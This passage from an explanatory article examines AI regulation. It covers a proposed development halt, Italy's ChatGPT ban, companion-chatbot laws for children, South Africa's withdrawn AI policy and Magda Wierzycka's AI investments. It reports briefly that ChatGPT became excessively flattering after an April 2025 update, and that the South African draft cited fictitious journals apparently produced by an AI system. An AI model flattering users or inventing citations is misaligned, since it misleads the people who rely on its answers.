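so the halt would save as many lives as it cost, on average, if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by 0.12 percentage points. Somebody who thinks that the danger is real and that a year of research would reduce it noticeably should accept the trade. Somebody who thinks that the danger is imaginary, or that a halt would only hand the lead to a less careful developer, should refuse it. No experiment can settle which of them is right, so the disagreement comes down to judgements about how hard future AI will be to control.

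Supporters also say that scientific AI systems could continue during a halt. That is true of specialised programs like AlphaFold, but it is less reassuring than it was a year ago, because Claude's part in the Riemann proof suggests that general-purpose models will make some of the discoveries. A halt could also preserve the concentration of power that Wierzycka dislikes, because newcomers would not be allowed to overtake the leading companies.

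### When Italy switched off ChatGPT

A ban on deployment is far easier than deletion, and Italy has tried one. At the end of March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, partly because ChatGPT didn't check whether its users were children. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after adding a question about age and giving users more control over their data.

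The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the ban as a natural experiment, following the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days, then recovered. Searches for tools that bypass internet restrictions rose at the same time, which probably explains much of the recovery.

The ban had some success as a threat, because it made a large company change its product within a month, but it was much less effective at keeping people away from AI. Programmers are better than most people at evading a block, though a determined 15-year-old is almost as good at it.

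### Drug trials and sandwich shops

Tegmark wants AI companies to need permission before they deploy their products. He told the town hall that a company making a pill that might increase suicidal thoughts in teenagers has to test for that before selling it. A café has to let a health inspector in before it opens, and it can't serve food that day if the inspector finds rats in the kitchen. Yet an American company could legally sell an AI girlfriend to 12-year-olds, he said. He thought this amounted to discrimination between industries.

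His argument is partly about incentives. He estimated that about 1% of the people at a big AI company work on safety, a much smaller share than at a biotechnology company, which can't sell anything until it has satisfied an independent regulator. He expects AI companies to put their best people on safety once their sales depend on it. He pointed out that biotechnology is thriving under these rules, so requiring approval needn't destroy an industry.

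He overstated the harm, since nobody has shown how many deaths chatbots have caused. His legal point was nearly right. By then California had a law on companion chatbots, but it allowed children to use them under certain conditions.

The comparison with drugs fits a companion app for children very well. The app has a stated purpose and a known group of users, and a regulator could ask about its net value to them. Researchers could randomly assign teenagers to use it or not for three months. Suppose that 10% of the teenagers without the app would have suicidal thoughts in that time, and the regulator wants to notice if the app raises this to 12%. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is

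n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The other numbers allow a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. With rates of 0.10 and 0.12, n is about 3,800, so the trial would need around 7,700 teenagers. That is only slightly more than the 7,200 students in the chatbot trial at 19 universities.

A trial that size couldn't detect a change in deaths, which are much rarer. The regulator would have to keep monitoring after approval, as drug regulators do. An ethics committee would also want evidence from adults first, and each trial would be expensive, which would favour large companies over start-ups. Still, an industry that hopes for millions of young customers could manage all of this.

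The comparison fits a general-purpose model badly. Doctors are testing rentosertib for a single disease, whereas people use the model behind ChatGPT for spreadsheets, legal letters, essays and companionship. In the Turkish maths experiment, both chatbots ran on GPT-4, but only one lowered exam scores. If a regulator had given GPT-4 a single verdict, it would have been wrong for one of the chatbots.

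Models also change much faster than pills. ChatGPT became excessively flattering after one update in April 2025, so a trial of the previous version would immediately have been out of date. The US Food and Drug Administration has a partial solution for medical devices that use AI. Under guidance it finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can get a plan for future updates approved in advance, and then needs no new application for each update that stays within the plan.

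It therefore makes more sense to approve particular uses, such as companionship or therapy for children, than to approve models. But children won't keep to the approved uses. A teenager who is refused an AI companion can confide in the chatbot that helps with her chemistry, and there would be long legal disputes over whether she was using it as a companion or a tutor.

Tegmark's café is the better comparison for general-purpose models, because a health inspector checks the kitchen rather than tasting every sandwich. California has moved in this direction. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws on independent checks of AI. The state will write rules for independent organisations that evaluate the safety of AI models, and it will keep a register of AI auditors, who can't depend financially on the companies they audit. Anthropic supported the laws, according to the Associated Press'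 *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026).

Bengio's proposed compulsory insurance would work more indirectly. An insurer that expected a chatbot to cause expensive lawsuits would charge its developer more, so the developer would save money by making the chatbot safer. Insurers are good at pricing frequent, moderate losses, but they have much less data on rare disasters, and no insurer could pay for the worst ones Bengio has in mind.

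### Rules for children's chatbots

By December 2026, several governments had rules that at least partly addressed Wierzycka's complaints about children, and Character.AI had adopted a rule of its own.

| | Who has to comply | Main rule for children | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 243 | Chatbots that can sustain a relationship with a user | Reminders that the chatbot is AI, and limits on sexual material | Since January 2026 |
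| California, Adam's Law | Companion chatbots | Time limits, and alerts to parents about self-harm | Signed in September 2026; risk assessments due from July 2027 in a June draft |
| Australia, online safety codes | Chatbots that can produce sexual or self-harm material, among other services | Age checks before users can get such material | Since March 2026 |
| China, measures on human-like AI | Services that imitate a person and interact emotionally | No virtual partners or relatives for minors | Since July 2026 |
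| European Union, AI Act | AI systems in general | No exploiting a child's age in ways that cause significant harm | Since February 2025 |
| Character.AI's own policy | Its own users, worldwide | No open-ended chat for under-18s | Since November 2025 |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and can keep up a relationship across conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service or technical help, simple voice assistants, and video-game characters that can't discuss topics like self-harm. ChatGPT probably falls under the law, which would therefore treat some homework helpers as companions.

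Every operator must have a published procedure for preventing suicidal content and for referring users in danger to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell the child that the chatbot is AI and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. During a continuing conversation, it must remind the child at least every three hours that the chatbot is AI and suggest a break. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

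Those duties are mild. A child who talks to a chatbot for 20 minutes ten times a day might never see the three-hour reminder. The reminder may do little anyway, because Cheng and colleagues found that flattery swayed people just as much when they believed an AI had written it. And an operator that doesn't ask for a user's age can easily be unaware that the user is a minor.

Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on the day he signed this law. It would have barred companies from offering chatbots to under-18s unless they could ensure that the chatbots wouldn't encourage self-harm or hold sexual conversations. He feared it would amount to a complete ban for minors, because no developer can guarantee that a large language model will never write such things.

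A year later California went further. Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI over his death, passed the state Senate by 39 votes to none, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026). Under the new law, operators have to determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026), so operators no longer benefit from not asking users' ages. A separate state law will help by letting apps request a user's age bracket from the phone's operating system or app store, according to CalMatters. But adults will have to either reveal something about their age or accept rules meant for children.

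*California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law also limits how long minors can spend with a chatbot and requires the operator to alert parents if it detects a threat of self-harm. Companies that fail to act could be liable in court. OpenAI supported the law, saying it keeps "continued access to useful AI tools". An alert could save a child's life, but it could also discourage a teenager from telling the chatbot anything, or inform a parent she is afraid of, so the details of how companies send alerts will matter a lot.

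Australia has concentrated on what chatbots produce. Its codes require companion services that can generate sexual material or encourage self-harm to check users' ages and keep such material from children, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. The codes don't stop a 14-year-old from having a chatbot as a best friend if it doesn't produce such material. The country's ban on social media accounts for under-16s doesn't prevent this either, because it doesn't cover stand-alone chatbots.

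Chinese regulators come closest to Wierzycka's argument. Their December 2025 draft barred developers from designing products with the goal of replacing social contact or making users dependent. It required a reminder after two hours of continuous use, a human to take over when a user talks of suicide, and a guardian's consent before a minor could use AI for emotional company. The final measures ban virtual partners and relatives for minors. China can enforce such rules more easily than most countries because online accounts are tied to people's real identities, which also makes it easier for the state to monitor what people say to their chatbots.

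The European Union's AI Act is much broader and has fewer provisions on companionship. It bans AI that exploits people's age-related vulnerability if this distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. A regulator would have to prove all of this to use the ban against an ordinary companion app. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Since August 2026 chatbots have also had to make clear that they are AI. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, with exceptions if parents agree.

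The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, such as marking exams or choosing between job applicants. Companies will have to assess the risks, keep records and arrange for human oversight. These duties were meant to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Companion chatbots aren't on the high-risk list as such, so the delay is more relevant to Wierzycka's worries about jobs than to those about friendship. The same amendment banned apps that produce fake nude images of real people. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission.

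Italy's data protection authority has already used an older European law against an AI companion. In 2025 it fined the developer of Replika €5 million under the EU's privacy rules, partly because the app had no effective age check.

Character.AI's policy is simpler than any of these laws. In October 2025, the company announced that it would limit under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then end these chats for them by 25 November. They can still make stories and videos with its characters. The company estimates users' ages with software and asks for proof in doubtful cases. By its own count, under-18s made up less than a tenth of its users, but that may be too low because children lie about their age. The ban doesn't stop under-18s from talking to competitors' chatbots.

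There is almost no evidence that any of this helps children. Operators in California won't start reporting their crisis referrals until July 2027, and the number of referrals won't show how many children were better off. Australia's social media ban led platforms to remove or restrict about 4.7 million accounts in its first weeks. Large companies can therefore act quickly on age limits, but the figure doesn't show what the children did next.

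The best evidence on time limits comes from video games, and it is discouraging. In 2019 China limited under-18s to an hour and a half of online games on most days. David Zendle and colleagues examined more than 7 billion hours of play in China and found no credible sign that heavy gaming became less common after the rule. Their data didn't separate children from adults, so a fall among children might not have shown up. Stricter enforcement since then may have worked better. Still, a government that limits chatbot use should measure whether the limit works.

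### South Africa's withdrawn AI policy

South Africa has no law specifically about AI. In 2026 it nearly had a draft policy, which would have been a first step towards one.

The government published a framework in August 2024 and received 32 comments on it. By February 2026 it had decided to leave AI to existing regulators in each sector rather than create a single AI regulator, according to Baker McKenzie's *South African AI policy moves towards approval* (2026). The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) appeared on 10 April, and the public had two months to comment. The 86-page draft proposed an AI ethics board, an ombudsperson and supercomputers for local start-ups. According to the law firm Michalsons, it also included duties for developers of high-risk AI and a "superfund".

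Officials planned to start with the most dangerous uses. In the first year, 2025/26, they would finish the policy and publish draft rules against unacceptable risks. Rules for high-risk uses would follow in the second year, and everything else in the third. But the first financial year ended on 31 March, before the draft policy came out. The department deliberately left much of the wording vague, with promises to "establish guidelines", because it wanted experts and companies to help fill in the details.

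Two weeks later News24 discovered that several of the academic journals in the references were fictitious. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April. SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) reports that he thought someone had most likely used citations from an AI system without checking them. He said the incident proved that people need to supervise AI vigilantly. It also illustrates Wierzycka's complaint about people who just type in a question and get an answer, though real references would not have improved the rule about children, the sentence she would have wanted most.

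The department appointed a seven-member panel to replace the bad references and recommend changes, and suspended two officials while it investigated, according to Polity's *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026). SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) reports that the Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June. A notice in the Government Gazette made it official on 12 June, according to ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026).

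The deadline for the new version keeps moving back. In May the panel aimed to get it to the Cabinet by November. By late October the date was March 2027, with public comment only after that, according to van Rooyen (2026) in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*. In November officials told a parliamentary committee that they had no mandate to brief it on the redraft. The committee was also considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026).

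A clear advantage of a dedicated Act is that it could make one regulator responsible for AI companions. Under the sector approach, responsibility could be split among the regulators for privacy, health, education and published content, and each could reasonably expect another to act. But a new regulator would need staff who understand AI, and South Africa would be competing for them with companies that pay much more.

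In the meantime, existing laws still apply to AI. acts.co.za's *Cabinet Approves Withdrawal of Draft National AI Policy* (2026) advised companies to ignore the draft and follow the Protection of Personal Information Act. With some exceptions, the Act forbids companies to process the personal information of anyone under 18 without the consent of a parent or guardian. It also restricts fully automated decisions with serious consequences, such as refusing someone a loan. Applied strictly, the consent rule could cover almost any child who confides in a chatbot, but there is no known case against a chatbot company.

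The withdrawn draft listed other laws relevant to AI. The Cybercrimes Act makes it a crime to share real or simulated intimate images of people without their consent, and the Films and Publications Act prohibits sexual images of children. The Consumer Protection Act might help a family whose child came to harm, because it can make a supplier liable for unsafe goods without proof of negligence and counts software as goods. No South African court seems to have decided whether a chatbot's conversation can be unsafe under that Act.

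None of these laws requires a chatbot to remind children that it isn't a person, or to direct them to a crisis line if they talk about suicide. For now, South African children get those protections only if a company chooses to extend to them what California or China requires for its own children.

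## Why does Wierzycka invest in AI if she would delete it?

In June 2026, van Niekerk told Wierzycka on air that she seemed to be contradicting herself by warning about AI while asking her clients to invest in it. "I'm always a world of contradictions," she replied. One reason she gives for buying shares in AI companies is that shareholders might restrain them. South Africa has few rules written for such companies.

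Press reports have made her position look more confused than it is by mixing up different investment products. In the June interview, she discussed Attentia, a fund that buys shares in some of the world's best-known AI companies. Adegboyega and Billionaires.Africa both treated the interview as a defence of her planned fund for South African start-ups, but she doesn't mention start-ups anywhere in the transcript.

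### Three ways to buy AI from Sygnia

Sygnia's oldest AI product is the FANG.AI exchange-traded fund, which it listed on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange in 2023, according to Adejumobi in *South Africa’s richest woman Magda Wierzycka launches AI startup fund*. An exchange-traded fund is a basket of investments that trades like a single share. FANG is investors' shorthand for Facebook, Amazon, Netflix and Google. Sygnia's staff choose the fund's holdings instead of copying an index. Wierzycka says that Davos alarmed her in January 2026, but by then her company had been selling AI investments for more than two years.

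Wierzycka announced the start-up fund in February 2026. Sygnia planned to put in some of its own capital, help founders with licences and marketing, and run a national competition for the best ideas, iAfrica reported. The fund was meant to be running, with its first money, within six months. In June, with two months to go, she was still preparing the launch and had not disclosed the fund's size or what it would invest in, according to Adegboyega.

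The Attentia Fund opened on 1 April. Sygnia's fund sheet gives its size as R300 million, or about $19 million, which is less than 0.1% of the money Sygnia manages. The fund invests in shares of leading AI and space companies, many of them unlisted, and may also invest in data, financial technology and quantum computing. By December it had stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Magda Wierzycka is rethinking Sygnia with AI, on a Claude subscription* (McLeod, 2026).

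Clients buy into Attentia through a life insurance policy and should expect to stay invested for at least seven years. Sygnia can delay withdrawals, because the fund may not be able to sell unlisted shares quickly. According to its website in late October, Sygnia still planned to list Attentia on the JSE, which should make it easier for clients to get out.

Attentia's main attraction was access to companies that most people couldn't invest in. That is less of an advantage now that anyone with an account at an international broker can buy shares in SpaceX, which listed in June, and Anthropic, which listed on 19 November. Wierzycka had told van Niekerk that the AI companies' valuations would go "way up" when they listed. Anthropic's was $965 billion in May. The company ended its first day of trading worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*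 (2026), so she was right about Anthropic, and Attentia's early clients may have done well.

### What Attentia costs

Sygnia charges Attentia's clients 1.5% a year, plus 20% of any return above the STeFI index, which measures what cash earns in short-term deposits and similar investments. Suppose that STeFI returns 7% in a year. Leaving aside the finer points of the calculation, the charge in any year when the fund beats 7% is

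fee = 1.5% + 20% × (the fund's return − 7%)

If the fund gains 30%, a client with R100,000 makes R30,000 and pays about R6,100 of it in fees (1.5% + 4.6% of the R100,000). If the fund gains 15%, the client pays R3,100. If it loses money, the client still pays about R1,500.

Cash is a low benchmark for such a risky fund. If global shares also rose 15% that year, a cheap index fund would have earned the client the same return for a small fraction of the fee. Yet Sygnia would collect R1,600 of its R3,100 as a reward for performance. Wierzycka described Sygnia to van Niekerk as "a low-cost provider", which may be fair for its index funds but isn't for this one. Stakes in unlisted companies take more work to find and value, which explains part of the difference in fees.

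These fees are small compared with Sygnia's 2025 profit after tax of R383.2 million. On R300 million, the basic charge brings in R4.5 million a year, and a 30% gain would add R13.8 million. Sygnia gains more from AI through the rest of its business, because asset managers generally charge a percentage of what they manage, so they earn more when share prices rise. *Sygnia shares rise as Wierzycka doubles down on AI boom* (Webster, 2026) reports that Wierzycka called AI the main theme in the markets in her half-yearly letter to shareholders, and that rising markets had added R8 billion to the portfolios Sygnia manages. Since she owns more than half of Sygnia, she would have a financial interest in the AI boom even without Attentia.

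### "For the better"

Sygnia says in the Attentia fund sheet that the technologies it is investing in have "the potential to exponentially change the world for the better". It recommends the fund to people who want high growth "while positively affecting humanity". Wierzycka is the first of the three portfolio managers it names. The fund opened 19 days after Eyewitness News reported that she had said AI adds zero value to the world.

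The two statements can just about be reconciled, because "potential" refers to the future and "adds" to the present, and the fund also invests in rockets and quantum computers. Somebody in Sygnia's marketing department may have written the sentence. But Wierzycka runs the company and helps manage the fund, and a client who read only the fund sheet would not know that she would like to delete the main products of the companies the fund invests in.

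Her June interview is closer to the fund sheet than to the March speech, because she didn't dispute AI's benefits to health, science and productivity. She also raised a benefit that Sidley hadn't mentioned, saying that data centres' heavy demand for electricity is drawing attention to renewable energy, which she called a "good development".

Wierzycka said that AI speeds up software development at her own company, Sygnia, and now helps its fund managers with research. They use ChatGPT and Claude on the most expensive subscriptions, although people still make the final decisions. According to McLeod, she was rethinking the whole company with AI by December, and TechCentral quoted her as saying, "All I need is a subscription to Claude".

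Companies don't usually pay top prices for something they find worthless, so Wierzycka's own account implies that AI has gross value for Sygnia. Taken literally, "zero value" is wrong unless what benefits Sygnia doesn't benefit the world at all.

If AI helps Sygnia spot an underpriced share before anyone else does, its clients gain, but whoever sold them the share loses about as much. But if AI helps Sygnia build the same software faster and for less money, and Sygnia passes on the saving in lower fees, its clients gain and no rival investor has to lose. The software is therefore the better counterexample to her March remark, though it doesn't account for the harms she would subtract from AI's benefits.

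She also promised her staff that "not a single person is going to lose their job". She expects technology to do more of the work while employees become "hands-on ambassadors" for clients. The promise is generous and easy to check, but it doesn't cover people Sygnia might never hire. Adejumobi puts the workforce at more than 300. If a tenth of 300 employees left each year and Sygnia didn't replace them, about 219 would remain after three years without any dismissals. Most of the white-collar jobs missing from the American economy disappeared in this way. Wierzycka's complaint was specifically about entry-level jobs, so the number of beginners Sygnia hires would be a better test of whether it is avoiding the harm she describes.

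### Wanting it gone and buying it anyway

Wierzycka can want to delete AI and still invest in it without contradicting herself. The delete button in her remark would remove AI for everyone, whereas refusing to invest would only keep Sygnia's money out of it. She may rank a world without AI first, a world with AI in which South Africans own some of it second, and a world with AI in which they own none of it last. Someone with those preferences would delete AI if they could, but since they can't, they would invest in it. Similarly, a taxpayer can vote to close a loophole while still using it.

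She seems to have meant this when she told van Niekerk that "the genie is out of the bottle". Billionaires.Africa calls it an argument from "competitive necessity" and quotes News24's less flattering summary, that if she can't press delete, she wants "first-mover advantage".

Consistency alone does not justify her investments, though. A shopkeeper who sells cigarettes to teenagers can also say that the teenagers would get them somewhere else. If AI harms children as much as Wierzycka believes, she needs to show that her investments do some good, or at least no further damage. She has offered two defences, each of which applies to a different fund.

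Wierzycka defends the start-up fund by saying it would keep talent and ownership in South Africa. She told iAfrica that American venture capital firms "will put $500,000 into the company, and suddenly they have the company". The founders then move abroad with their ideas, and South Africans pay to import the result. This is a sensible argument about who receives the gains from AI, but it doesn't address the harms. An AI companion made in Cape Town would be no better for a lonely child than one made in California. Many start-ups also build their products on large language models that they rent from American companies, so some of the revenue would leave the country anyway.

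The same argument counts against Attentia, which takes South African savings and puts them into American companies. A better defence of Attentia, which she didn't make to van Niekerk, is that if the owners of AI are going to receive a growing share of the world's income, South Africans may be safer owning a small stake in AI, because their shares would rise for the same reason that their wages fell. But Sygnia intends the fund for "sophisticated investors" who can spare the money for years, which excludes the young people who can't find a first job.

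### Can shareholders rein in an AI company?

Her second defence, which she gave in June while discussing Attentia, is that responsible investors can "rein in AI deployment". If they stay away, she said, the result is "a completely unregulated Wild West". She compared this approach to ESG investing, which considers environmental, social and governance questions.

Economists have long debated whether an investor who dislikes what a company does should sell the shares or keep them and vote. *Exit versus Voice* (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2022), by Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, compares the two. It models companies that can either keep causing harm or pay to stop, and shareholders who care at least slightly about other people.

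Suppose a chatbot company has 1,000 equal shareholders, and a safeguard would cost it R10 million but spare children R50 million worth of harm. Each shareholder would lose R10,000. Suppose one shareholder cares only a thousandth as much about a stranger's loss as about her own. The children would gain R50 million and the other shareholders would lose about R10 million, a net gain to others of about R40 million. She values that at about R40,000, more than the R10,000 she would lose, so she will vote for the safeguard if she votes as though hers were the deciding vote. A majority of shareholders like her would pass it, even though none of them is especially generous.

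Selling works less well in their model. When conscientious investors sell, the price drops a little and people who don't mind the harm buy the shares cheaply. The company has a reason to change only if the fall in its share price would cost its owners more than the safeguard. Each seller also gives up a good investment for very little effect, and so is tempted to leave the selling to others. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales conclude that voting achieves the best result when most investors are socially responsible. When most are purely selfish, the responsible minority will lose every vote, so selling or boycotting works better, though it usually falls short of the ideal.

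Other research suggests that selling has little effect. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated that ethical investors had barely raised the cost of capital for the companies they avoid, because other investors readily buy the shares. Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue found that polluting companies tend to pollute more when raising money costs them more. An AI company short of cash might similarly cut its safety research before its sales team.

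Alex Edmans, Doron Levit and Jan Schneemeier partly defend selling. They argue that investors should hold the better companies in a harmful industry and sell if these companies stop making an effort, since a company has no reason to improve if investors will avoid it whatever it does. Attentia could do this by publishing the standards it expects of AI developers and selling its shares in any developer that fails to meet them. Sygnia's fund sheet contains no such standards and no commitment to press companies about children or anything else. Wierzycka didn't tell van Niekerk what she would ask the companies to change.

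So she has good grounds for thinking that a boycott by Sygnia would achieve almost nothing. But her defence also requires that buying the shares achieves something, and for that she needs votes. If Attentia had put its entire R300 million into Anthropic in May, at about R16 to the dollar, its stake would have been

R300 million ÷ 16 = $18.75 million

$18.75 million ÷ $965 billion = 0.0019%

or about one part in 51,000. The real stake must be smaller, because Attentia also owns part of OpenAI. At Anthropic's closing value on its first day of trading, the same money would have bought only 0.0011%. Even if Sygnia had put all R461 billion that it looks after into Anthropic in May, it would have owned just 3%.

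Large stakes haven't always come with votes either. In early 2025 Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no voting rights and no seat on the board, according to court documents obtained by the *New York Times*. Anthropic had also given the power to choose most of its directors to a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. At OpenAI a non-profit foundation appoints the board. Both companies say these arrangements help keep the pursuit of profit from overriding their missions, but the arrangements also leave less power to shareholders who want more caution.

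Attentia's clients are even further from having a vote, because they own a policy whose value depends on the fund's investments. Sygnia's life insurance company owns the investments, so Sygnia would cast any votes. This doesn't necessarily weaken Wierzycka's argument, because Sygnia is the responsible investor she has in mind.

But small funds often buy unlisted shares through a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold them. The vehicle's manager casts any votes, and the fund has only a claim on the vehicle. The fund sheet doesn't make clear whether Attentia holds its stakes this way. In August 2025 OpenAI warned that it would not recognise sales of its shares that broke its transfer rules, including sales through such vehicles, and that such sales would be worth nothing to the buyer. There is no sign that this applies to Attentia. If Sygnia lists Attentia on the JSE, Attentia's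 shareholders should get votes at its meetings, where they could at least ask how it is using its influence.

Owning the shares also gives Wierzycka a reason to be lenient with the companies. Sygnia's fund sheet lists regulation among the risks that all of Attentia's holdings share. She came home from Davos wanting someone to regulate against AI, and she now manages money for people who would probably lose some of it if a government imposed severe rules.

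It is also hard to accuse her of doing much harm, because all of Attentia's money would have been 0.03% of the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in May. If Attentia bought from an existing shareholder, Anthropic received nothing from the sale. Anthropic would be training the same models without Sygnia's involvement.

### Where a small investor could matter

A tiny shareholder can sometimes win by persuading large ones. In 2021 the American investment firm Engine No. 1, which owned about 0.02% of the oil company ExxonMobil, proposed its own candidates for the board because it thought Exxon was unprepared for a world that used less oil. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, three of the world's biggest asset managers, backed some of them, and three of the candidates won seats. Engine No. 1's percentage stake was about ten times the share of Anthropic that Attentia could have bought.

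Winning seats on Exxon's board is the best precedent for what Wierzycka says responsible investors can do, but it depended on conditions that may not hold for AI companies. Exxon's ordinary shareholders could elect the whole board, and many were already unhappy with their returns, while Anthropic's investors have had no such complaint. Winning the seats also didn't turn Exxon away from oil. In 2024 the company completed a takeover of Pioneer, a large American oil producer, for about $60 billion.

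Sygnia might have more influence through its index funds than through Attentia. A global index fund holds shares in companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent, and those shares usually carry votes. Sygnia could use its votes to support proposals on children's safety and publish how it voted. It would still be a small shareholder, and at some companies the founders can outvote everyone else. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls around 60% of the votes at Meta, which offers its own AI companions.

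Her argument works much better for start-ups. If $500,000 is enough to take over a young South African company, as she told iAfrica, then R300 million is enough to take over 37. Early investors often get a seat on the board and a veto over major decisions. Sygnia's contracts could bar a company from offering AI companions to children, or require it to test a product for schools in a randomized trial before selling it widely. Children could still use ChatGPT, so this wouldn't do much about the harms that worry her most.

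A start-up fund could also pay for useful things that other investors neglect. If it were willing to wait for returns, it could back cancer research, like that of the biotechnology company Whittaker mentioned at Davos, or a company building AI tutors that make pupils try a problem before getting help. Either would fit Wierzycka's view of AI far better than a stake in OpenAI does.
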